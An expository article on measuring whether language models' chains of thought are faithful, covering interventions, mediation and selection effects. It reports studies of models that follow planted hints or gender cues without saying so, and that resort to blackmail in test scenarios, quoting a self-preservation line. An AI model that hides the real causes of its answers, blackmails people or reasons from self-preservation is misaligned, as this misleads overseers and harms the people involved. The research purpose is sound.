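Newer evidence suggests that Nisbett and Wilson were too pessimistic, at least about deliberate choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and were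 paid more for greater accuracy, scored 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People apparently knew something about their choices that observers couldn't infer from the choices alone.

But these reports didn't cause the choices either. The weights guided the choices first and informed the reports later, so the causal graph is still a fork. The report will remain accurate in unfamiliar cases if the common cause is the real basis of the decision, but if it is a belief about how people usually decide, the report will be accurate only when people do decide that way.

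### When the action produces the rationale

A choice may also cause the report that follows it. Someone who has picked the right-most stockings has to find something good to say about that pair. The graph then has an arrow from A to R, and the report can predict the action very well because its writer already knew the action.

Much of the text that researchers have used to train and test explanations was written this way. In the two datasets of human explanations that Hase and colleagues scored, crowdworkers saw each question with its correct answer and explained why it was right. Some early systems were also designed to explain choices that had already been made. In *Rationalization*, from 2017, Upol Ehsan and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud while they played the arcade game Frogger. They then trained a network to translate a game-playing program's situation and move into the kind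 of thing a human player would have said. The program chose its moves without using this language.

Robot developers now use backward-written rationales as training data. A driving or manipulation dataset records what an expert did but not what, if anything, the expert was thinking. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, fill the gap with a method called R&B-EnCoRe:

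1. For each recorded situation and expert action, an existing AI model writes several kinds of remark. For a robot arm there are seven, including a plan, a list of visible objects, the next movement and the reason for that movement.
2. A program makes several versions of each rationale by dropping remarks at random.
3. One model trains on these versions in two roles. In the first, it sees only the input, writes a rationale and then acts. In the second, it sees the input and the expert's action and writes a rationale to fit.
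4. For each recording, the model in its second role writes a number of candidate rationales. Each receives a weight, and the program picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
5. A new model trains on the picked rationales, in the order input, rationale, action.

The weight compares the two roles. With p for the first and q for the second, it is

w(R) = p(R, A | X) / q(R | X, A) = p(R | X) · p(A | X, R) / q(R | X, A)

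Suppose the expert moved a robot arm left to reach a bottle of ketchup, and the two candidate rationales are "move left" and "there is a bowl on the table". A model that has seen the action writes each with probability q = 0.3. Given only the input, it writes "move left" with probability 0.2 and then takes the expert's action with probability 0.9, so the weight is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.6. It writes the remark about the bowl with probability 0.3 and then takes the expert's action with probability 0.3, so the weight is 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 0.3. The program therefore picks "move left" two times out of three. Dividing by q corrects for hindsight, because a rationale that the model tends to write only after seeing the action has a high q and a low weight.

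Ganai and colleagues call the value of a kind of remark its information benefit. It is the amount by which including the remark brings the model's predictions closer to the expert's actions:

ΔI = KL(expert ‖ model without the remark) − KL(expert ‖ model with the remark)

If the model gives the expert's action a probability of 0.4 without the remark and 0.8 with it, the benefit is log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1 bit. Ganai and colleagues prove that the weights estimate this benefit, provided that the random dropping in step 2 does not depend on the action and the model has learned the training data well. When they added subjective comments about the weather to the rationales for legged robots, about 37% of the rationales the filter picked still contained one, a lower share than for any other kind of remark.

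The information benefit measures the dependence between the text and the action. Here that dependence can't come from the text's effect on the action, because the expert had finished moving before any of the text existed.

Even so, the picked rationales were good training material. A robot arm trained on them succeeded in 79.5% of attempts at simulated household tasks, compared with 78.6% for one trained on all seven kinds of remark and 75.9% for one trained without text. It also produced half as much text as the arm trained on all seven kinds. On a navigation test for legged and wheeled robots, where 100 means following the expert's path exactly, the score was 39.4 with the picked rationales and 19.6 with all the remarks. For a driving model, the collision rate in planned paths fell from 0.38% to 0.30%.

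One test used a real robot arm on nine tasks, such as putting a pepper in a basket. The arm succeeded in 80% of trials when trained on picked rationales, 63% when trained on all the remarks, and 53% when trained without text. Ganai and colleagues stopped the robot from generating text during this test to save time, so rationales can't have steered any particular movement. The rationales had improved the robot's actions by changing what it learned in training.

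In normal use, the robot writes a rationale before it acts, and its movement may well depend on that rationale, but the origin of the training data doesn't show whether it does. Ganai and colleagues also ran the real arm with its text switched on, and it again beat the arm trained on all the remarks when there were distracting objects. However, the two arms differed in their training as well as in what they wrote, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing. To test that effect, someone would have to change the text of a single trained robot and see whether it moved differently.

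### Keeping only some of the cases

R&B-EnCoRe keeps text that correlates with the expert's action. Such selection can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose separate fair coin tosses determine the direction shown on the hospital robot's screen and the direction it travels. The two directions match on half of all trips, and I(R; A | X) is 0. A supervisor assumes that the mismatches are malfunctions and deletes them from the log. In the remaining trips, the two directions always match, and I(R; A | X) is 1 bit.

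In the graph, R and A each have an arrow into a third variable, K, which records whether the trip stays in the log. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Two independent causes usually become statistically dependent when an analyst looks only at cases where their collider has a particular value.

Researchers who study faithfulness sometimes keep only the questions that a model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how this affects one kind of score. They gave models arithmetic problems in which later values depend on earlier ones. They changed one intermediate value, had a program calculate the new correct answer, and gave the model the altered problem separately. The model passed if it gave the new answer.

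Let M be 1 if the model passes on the altered problem, and C be 1 if it answered the original correctly. The pass rate among correctly answered problems is E[MC]/E[C], where E stands for an average over all problems, and the overall pass rate is E[M]. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap = E[MC]/E[C] − E[M] = Cov(M, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov(M, C) is the covariance, E[MC] − E[M]·E[C], which is positive when passing and being correct tend to go together. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 original problems correctly, passed on 507 altered ones, and did both on 299. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives a gap of 7.4 percentage points. A researcher who kept only the correct answers would therefore report a pass rate of 58.1%, compared with 50.7% for all the problems. The gaps for three other models were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the two smallest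 could be due to chance.

Differences in difficulty between problems explain part of the gap. A model is more likely to fail both versions of a hard problem, so discarding its wrong answers leaves the easier problems, where it also passes more often. The number of operations in a problem accounts for about 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. A positive gap isn't very surprising, since a model that can solve a problem can probably solve a slightly altered one. The score is also a rather indirect measure of faithfulness, because Pan and Pan altered the problems and left the model's written reasoning alone, so a model could pass by solving the altered problem without using what it wrote.

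Pan and Pan also describe a true collider. A model can reach a correct answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, such as copying a hint. Any correct answer that didn't come from a shortcut must have come from the reasoning, so looking only at correct answers links the two even if they were originally unrelated. This selection could reverse a ranking of models. In one of their calculated examples, a model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50.4% on correct answers, while one that relies on it 70% of the time scores only 30.8%. The effect remains theoretical, because they detected no use of shortcuts in their main experiments. They advise scoring every answer, right or wrong, where possible.

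### Rationales that announce the action

Sometimes a rationale predicts an action just because it names it. Suppose the robot's screen shows "I am going left because the lift on the right is busy." Call the announcement N and the stated reason G. Mutual information splits into a part for each:

I(R; A | X) = I(N; A | X) + I(G; A | X, N)

If the robot always does what it announces, then N removes all uncertainty about the direction and the second term is 0. The rationale scores 1 bit whether the lift is busy, idle or nonexistent. Leakage scores are designed to correct for this, but a plain measure of dependence counts the information in the first four words as if it came from the whole rationale.

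Ericsson and Simon describe a 1963 analysis of an experiment in which people stated the rule they were following as they sorted illustrated cards. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. Ericsson and Simon take this as evidence that what people say is consistent with what they do. It is, but someone who picked a pile on a hunch and then stated a rule that fitted it would be just as consistent.

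R&B-EnCoRe selects text for how well it predicts the action. Among the remarks for the simulated robot arm, it favoured "Move", a short description of the coming movement, over "Move Explain", the justification for the movement, which added little information about the action. This suits a developer who wants a fast and capable robot, but it discards the remark that would be more useful to an engineer who wants to know why the arm moved.

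An announcement can still be a cause. If the wheels' controller reads the word "left" on the screen and turns the wheels accordingly, changing that word will change the robot's direction, but changing "busy" to "broken" won't.

### Causes that carry no information

A rationale can also cause an action without the two being dependent, at least when dependence means I(R; A | X). Suppose a language model always picks the most probable token, and a user asks it to multiply 17 by 24. It writes "340 + 68" and answers "408". Suppose a mask, like the one Jia and colleagues used, also prevents the model from drawing on the prompt when it writes the answer. The graph is then X → R → A, so the question affects the answer only through the rationale.

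Because the model always gives the same response to this prompt, I(R; A | X) is 0. But if an experimenter changes the text to "340 + 78", the model will answer "418".

Leaving out the condition on X doesn't solve the problem. Over a large set of multiplication questions, I(R; A) is at its maximum for a model that uses its written sum to get the answer, because the sum always determines the answer. It would be equally high for a model that worked out each answer directly from the prompt and wrote the sum without using it. The conditional measure is 0 for both models, so neither measure distinguishes them.

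A rationale and an action can therefore be statistically dependent even if the rationale did not cause the action. The hospital robot's screen, for example, provides 1 bit of information about the action but has no effect on it. Dependence is not necessary for causation either, since the written sum provides 0 bits and has all of the effect.

A log of the deterministic model's work never contains the same prompt with two different rationales, so it provides no evidence of what the model would have answered after a different one. To get that evidence, someone has to give the model a different rationale. If the model instead samples its tokens at random, the same prompt will produce several chains of thought, and an overseer can compare the answers that follow them.

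## Definitions that ask what happens when the rationale is changed

Two hospital robots with identical records behaved differently once a technician typed the message on the screen herself. Interventional faithfulness turns her test into a definition. A rationale is faithful in this sense if replacing it with another would change the action in the way that the meanings of the two texts imply. For two rationales r and r′ that support different actions, the definition requires

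P(A | X, do(R = r)) ≠ P(A | X, do(R = r′))

with each text making the action it supports more likely. If r and r′ mean the same thing in different words, the two sides should be equal.

In the multiplication example, changing "340 + 68" to "340 + 78" moved the model's answer from 408 to 418, as the definition requires. Reordering the sum as "68 + 340" should leave the answer at 408. A model whose answer changes in both cases is sensitive to the text but not to its meaning, so a good experiment includes both kinds of edit. Pan and Pan, who edited problems rather than rationales, paired each edit that should change the answer with a placebo edit that should not.

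One way to measure the size of the effect is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here, the two sets are the probabilities of the robot's actions after someone types "left" and after someone types "right". The distance is 0 for the hospital robot whose wheels follow a hidden coin and 0.9 for the one whose controller reads the screen, although the two screens are equally informative.

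In a long chain of thought, experimenters usually change a single step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) writes this as do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where sₖ is step k and s′ₖ is its replacement, and has the model regenerate all later steps. Those steps depend on the changed one, so keeping the old versions would make the text contradict itself.

### Two tests that share a name

Researchers also use "faithfulness" for the results of a different experiment, in which they edit the input and check whether the change appears in the rationale. Siegel and colleagues call what this experiment measures explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the generated text, which researchers test by editing that text.

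A rationale can correctly report why a model made a decision without affecting that decision, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model approves loans purely by postcode and, after each decision, writes "because of the applicant's postcode". If an experimenter changes the postcode and the decision changes, the explanation correctly reports why. But editing the explanation can't change the decision, because the model has already made it.

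Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, produced the opposite case. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, over 99% of the lists included the expected name, in this example Einstein. They then planted a sentence in the model's chain of thought giving a reason to leave that name out. The share of lists that included it fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. When asked why the name was missing, the models often gave an unrelated explanation, for instance that Einstein overshadows other scientists. They disclosed the planted reason in 1% to 18% of cases when it was a hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% when it was more respectable. The planted text caused the omission, and the later explanation usually misreported the cause.

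Siegel and colleagues give two reasons to measure the properties separately. As models improve, they may solve more tasks without needing written reasoning, so their answers may not depend on it. A model could also depend on its text but use words differently from people, so the text would be a cause of the answer but a poor explanation of it.

### Editing the rationale

Many later experiments follow Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took a language model's chains of thought on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered them in four ways:

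- *Truncation.* They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.
- *Planted mistakes.* They put an error into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the text said 20% instead of 24%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.
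- *Paraphrase.* They reworded the text. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against a hidden code in the exact wording.
- *Filler.* They replaced the text with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than with no text at all, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain why written reasoning helps.

Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful, and did not treat any of them as proof of faithfulness. They also found that answers can depend on the written reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but cutting it short affected the answers more than on any other set except algebra.

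*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that truncation shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while a planted mistake shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model might be able to answer a question without its reasoning and still follow an error planted there.

These edits leave some doubt about what the answer ought to become. *Breaking the Chain* removes the doubt by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the decision. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade follows from the items' weights. The experiment has five steps:

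1. The model fills in the structure (the rubric, in this case) and gives its decision.
2. A program applies the rule to the structure and checks whether the result matches the decision.
3. The researchers edit the structure. If it was right, they introduce an error that changes the implied decision. If it was wrong, they correct it.
4. The model receives the same input with the edited structure and decides again.
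5. The program checks whether the new decision matches the edited structure.

The table gives averages over twelve models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters.

| Task | What the model fills in | Decision matched before the edit | Decision matched before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
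| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Trace of each variable | 46% | 23% |

On the programming task, about half of the decisions that had matched the model's own trace did not follow the edited one. Suppose a program adds 3 to a number and doubles the result, and the input is 4. The model writes that the first step gives 7 and the second gives 14, and it answers 14. The answer matches the trace whether the model read it off the trace or worked it out again from the program. If the researchers change the 7 to an 8, a model that uses the trace will answer 16, while one that goes back to the program will still answer 14. The drop in agreement therefore identifies decisions that were consistent with the trace but didn't rely on it.

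The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own traces more often than any other model did (74% of the time) but followed edited traces least often (17%).

Some of the drop may occur because a model accepts the edited structure but then misapplies the rule. To check, the researchers gave eight models a tool that applies the rule exactly, so a model only had to pass the structure to it. In most cases the drop shrank to less than 3 percentage points. *Breaking the Chain* concludes that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the rule. But the tool also prevents the model from deciding in any other way, so the drop would have shrunk even if the models had been ignoring the structure. Comparing models gives better evidence, because difficulty with the rule should cause a smaller drop in models that are better at applying it. On the programming task, the drop was 13 points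 for the smallest Qwen model and 58 for the largest, which is presumably the best at working out what a program does.

When a trace contradicts the program, a model might also reasonably treat the trace as the mistake. The researchers therefore told two models that somebody might have altered the structure and that it overrode everything else. The results were mixed. For Qwen-3 8B, the share of decisions that matched both times rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in checking claims.

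Training the same model to follow edits raised the grading figure to 73%. When the model checked claims, the training raised agreement before the edit from 72% to 93%, but agreement both before and after the edit went from 31% to 29%. An overseer who looked only at whether the checklist matched the verdict would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was no more likely to follow a changed checklist.

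Models also followed edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that corrected them. This makes it harder for a doctor or teacher to fix a model's decision by correcting its checklist.

### Editing the input

In the usual input-side test, which Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint affected the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them.

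Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, repeated the test in 2025 on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young also tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that appealed to a user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

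These rates depend on how researchers classify cases and which text they count as the rationale. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 points. Using a simple keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

Some of the evidence against written reasoning doesn't involve planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers that models reached through plainly illogical steps without admitting it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own reasoning in a separate session, it identified a clearly illogical step in all 13 cases that humans had confirmed.

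Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation can avoid being penalized for omissions by repeating the whole question. They therefore inserted random words into questions and measured the correlation between how far each word shifted the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For example, the text "three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" leaves open whether the horses are scrawny. When the researchers made the horses "joyous", the model's probability that they were not scrawny rose to nearly 1, and its explanation mentioned that they were joyous. For the largest Llama 2 model, the correlation was 0.41 on questions like this one. It was only 0.08 on commonsense questions, because the explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned unimportant words nearly as often as important ones.

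In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to whole concepts, such as a job candidate's age or gender. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. The model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

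For each concept, Matton and colleagues compute two numbers. The causal effect is the average change in the model's answers when an editor, in their case another language model, alters the concept:

CE = average over alternative values of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

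One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and GPT-4o is asked which of them is generally incompetent. It nearly always replied that it couldn't tell, and its explanations always cited what the men were doing (EE = 1), although this had almost no effect on the answer (CE = 0.03). Their wealth had a large effect (CE = 0.64), but the explanations never mentioned it (EE = 0). The men's reason for being there had almost no effect (CE = 0.03) and was never mentioned either (EE = 0). The correlation between CE and EE across these three concepts is −0.5. Matton and colleagues estimate −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. When they removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Safety training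 had probably taught it to avoid judging people when a question mentions social class, but it gave the question's ambiguity as its reason.

Averaged over 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The samples are small and the 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on social bias), so the ranking of the models isn't reliable. The individual cases are more convincing, because the researchers changed one fact in each and saw the answers change.

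### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithfulness. A chain of thought compresses a large computation into a few sentences and can't mention everything that mattered. In their view, a rationale that leaves out the hint may be incomplete but still accurate about what it includes.

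They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought. Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They also retrained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the chains of thought that they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was made to forget it.

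Their third experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. If n chains of thought lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the probability that a random selection of k contains at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for the model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. With hints in the form of metadata or black squares beside the right answer, it hardly rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava take the difference as a sign that models have often reasoned about the professor's opinion even when they don't mention it.

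A simpler explanation of the figures is that models may just mention some hints more often than others. If each chain of thought independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is still below 2%. This difference alone could produce a steep curve for one hint and a flat curve for another. An overseer usually reads one rationale, which in the first example has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint.

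Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence that hints can act through text that never mentions them comes from chains of thought that models had written under the professor's hint. When they pasted these after the same questions without the hint, the hinted answer became more likely. Mediation analysis, which divides an effect between different routes, starts from experiments like this. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that as they pasted in more sentences from a hinted chain of thought, the unhinted model usually drifted gradually towards the hinted answer. "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was also 30% less common in hinted reasoning.

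So a rationale that omits the hint may well be a cause of the answer, and critics who call all such text an afterthought are wrong. But the rationale still misleads anyone who wants to know why the model chose B. It gives reasons for B on the merits, though the model would probably have argued for another answer if the professor had said nothing. The nursing explanations were incomplete in the same way, and would have led a reader to conclude that swapping the candidates' genders made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Their results are a good reason not to conclude that a rationale had no effect just because it omits the hint.

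The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to judge whether a text mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it flagged were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that didn't contain the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### When the edit is the problem

The definition of interventional faithfulness compares two rationales but doesn't specify the source of the second. Most experimenters write it themselves, borrow it from elsewhere or have another model write it. This text may be unlike anything the model would produce, and the model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. For example, replacing a rationale with a row of dots might change the answer because the model needed its reasoning, or because the unusual input disrupted its processing.

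Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. In scenarios where models sometimes resort to blackmail, they inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, barely changed the blackmail rate. On-policy sentences, which the model itself had generated at that point, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

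A model may also find an error in the text and correct it. Its answer then stays the same, as if it had ignored the text, although it had to use the text to find the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) measured how such recoveries affect the length of the reasoning. Inserting random text often made the rest of the reasoning more than 50% longer. Paraphrasing shortened it by about 60% for most models and made them less likely to recover, apparently because the new style expressed less doubt. Paraphrasing, which many experimenters use as a harmless control, can therefore change how a model reasons.

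Different edits can also lead to different conclusions about the same text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of made-up facts to look up, such as who is related to whom, with every name a nonsense word. They changed one step either by replacing the name in the text or by activation patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the model's internal activity at that name with activity from a run in which the name was different. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the one the new name implied in 88.2% of text edits and 76.9% of patches. The difference was 20 percentage points on the shortest chains and 7 on the longest.

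Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. But when they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the answer certainly depends on, the answer changed only 83% of the time. Patching evidently misses some real effects, so part of the difference between the two methods' results may come from patches that failed. The methods also differ in that a text edit remains visible to the model for the rest of its reasoning, while a patch alters one layer of its internal processing at one point.

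### Resampling the model's own alternatives

To avoid implausible edits, Macar and colleagues let the model write the alternatives. To test a sentence, they delete it and everything after it, then have the model continue from that point 100 times. In some continuations, the next sentence means much the same as the deleted one, and in others it means something different. The importance of the sentence is

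KL(actions when the replacement has a different meaning ‖ actions with the original sentence)

If the model blackmails at the same rate either way, the importance is 0. A standard language model has no hidden source of randomness once the preceding text is fixed, so its sampling works like a randomised experiment. The actions that follow a sentence in these continuations have the same probabilities as if the researchers had inserted the sentence themselves.

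Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may express it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out of the text, and they call the number of attempts the idea's resilience. They then compare the model's actions when the idea is completely absent from the text with its actions after the original sentence.

They used this method on sentences that gave self-preservation as a reason for blackmail, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In four models, the idea disappeared after about one to four attempts, and its absence hardly affected the decision (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. By this measure, self-preservation had little to do with the action, even though a reader would naturally take it as the motive.

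Looking only at texts where an idea never returns is a form of selection, because what the model writes later depends partly on the sentence that replaced the original. A model that has dropped the plan may also stop writing about its survival, which would make self-preservation look more important than it is. The tiny effect of self-preservation is therefore more credible, unless an opposite bias cancelled a real effect.

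Resampling also can't separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effects of whatever tends to come with it. Replacements that express doubt may also be longer or mention a different plan, and any of these differences could change the action. If a model writes the same reason on every attempt, resampling produces no alternatives to compare it with, and the experimenter has to go back to writing one by hand.

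## Definitions that ask how much of the effect passes through the rationale

Changing a rationale can show that it affects the action, but not how much of the input's effect passes through it. A car might brake slightly more often when its rationale mentions a pedestrian, even though the camera images directly account for nearly all of its braking. Some researchers therefore define faithfulness by mediation. A rationale is a mediator if the input affects the rationale and the rationale affects the action. On this definition, a rationale is faithful to the extent that the input's effect on the action passes through it.

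### Direct and indirect effects

The usual definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). One of Pearl's examples is a lawsuit over discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision indirectly, through qualifications, and directly, through the employer's prejudice. The legal issue is the direct effect, so a court has to ask whether the employer would have hired a rejected woman if she had been a man with the same qualifications.

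For a system that writes a rationale, let x be the input of interest and x* a baseline to compare it with, such as the same road with and without an obstacle. R(x) is the rationale the system would write for x, and A(x, r) is the action it would take if the input were x and the rationale were r. With E for an average over many runs, the effects are:

- *Total effect:* E[A(x, R(x))] − E[A(x*, R(x*))]. The input changes, and the rationale changes with it.
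- *Natural direct effect:* E[A(x, R(x*))] − E[A(x*, R(x*))]. The input changes, but the rationale stays as it would have been at the baseline.
- *Natural indirect effect:* E[A(x*, R(x))] − E[A(x*, R(x*))]. The input stays at the baseline, but the rationale becomes the one the system would have written for x.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, a doctor would have to give each patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin that the same patient would have taken without the drug. The doctor would need to observe the patient both with and without the drug, which is rarely possible. This is easy with a language model, because a researcher can record the model's rationale for x*, start again, and give the model x with that rationale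 pasted in. When Zaman and Srivastava pasted hinted reasoning after unhinted questions, they measured a natural indirect effect.

### A car that mentions obstacles

Suppose a self-driving car encounters an obstacle in half of its scenes. Before it acts, it writes a sentence that mentions an obstacle with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. The car's chance of stopping depends on both the obstacle and the sentence.

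| Obstacle | Mention | Share of scenes | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 45% | 0.95 |
| Present | No | 5% | 0.85 |
| Absent | Yes | 5% | 0.15 |
| Absent | No | 45% | 0.05 |

When there is an obstacle, the car stops with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.94. When there isn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.06. The total effect of the obstacle is therefore 0.88.

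The direct effect is the change in the car's probability of stopping when an obstacle is on the road but the text mentions it only as often as it would on a clear road. That probability is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.86, which is 0.80 above the baseline of 0.06. The indirect effect is the change when the road is clear but the text mentions an obstacle as often as if there were one. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.14, or 0.08 above the baseline, so about nine-tenths of the obstacle's effect does not pass through the text.

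An observer who sees only the text and the stops will find that the car stops in 87% of scenes with a mention and 13% of scenes without one, a difference of 74 percentage points. But if an engineer forces a mention in every scene, the car stops 55% of the time, and if she removes every mention, it stops 45% of the time, so the mention itself makes a difference of only 10 points. The other 64 arise because obstacles cause both mentions and stops.

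I(R; A) is about 0.44 bits, nearly half of the uncertainty about whether the car will stop. I(R; A | X), the information the text adds for an observer who already knows whether there is an obstacle, is only about 0.009 bits. Neither figure gives the share of the effect that passes through the text. A second car could mention obstacles just as often but brake based only on the sentence, stopping 87% of the time after a mention and 13% of the time otherwise. I(R; A) would again be 0.44 bits, but the obstacle would have no direct effect on braking. I(R; A | X) does distinguish the two cars, because it is 0.17 bits for the second. But it would be 0 for any car that wrote and acted without randomness, whether or not the effect passed through the text.

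In the first car, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because a mention raises the chance of stopping by 10 points whether or not there is an obstacle. They don't always add up. Suppose a car stops only if there is an obstacle and its text mentions it, and the text mentions obstacles exactly when they are there. The total effect is 1, but both natural effects are 0 because neither an obstacle nor a mention stops the car alone. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses a variant that defines the indirect effect as the total minus the direct effect. This makes the parts always add up, and here it attributes the whole effect to the text. Defining the direct effect as the total minus the indirect effect would instead attribute the whole effect to the camera. When the two only work in combination, any single figure for the text's share is arbitrary.

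These calculations also assume that only the obstacle affects both the text and the stopping. If a hidden state inside the car also affected both, like the coin in the hospital robot, the same table could describe a car that never responds to a forced mention.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues divide mediation into three requirements for a chain of thought:

- *Sufficiency:* the text determines the answer, so H(A | R) is low.
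- *Completeness:* once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(X; A | R) is close to 0.
- *Necessity:* the answer depends causally on the text, so changing the text changes the answer.

The first car in the obstacle example does rather badly on all of these definitions. Its sentence leaves 0.56 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about stopping, the presence of an obstacle accounts for another 0.24 bits, and forcing a mention of an obstacle makes only a small difference.

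If a car's text always mentions obstacles correctly but its brakes respond only to the camera, the text scores perfectly on sufficiency and completeness even though it has no effect. A researcher can calculate these two properties from a log, but has to change the text to check necessity. A chain of thought that omits an influential hint can be necessary but incomplete.

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by having a separate reference model predict the answer from the chain of thought alone, then recording the model's uncertainty. They measure the other two properties in two ways.

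*Masking* cuts off one source of information while the model produces its answer, and the KL divergence measures how far the answer's probabilities move:

KL-DE = KL(p(A | X, R) ‖ p(A | R))

KL-Nec = KL(p(A | X, R) ‖ p(A | X))

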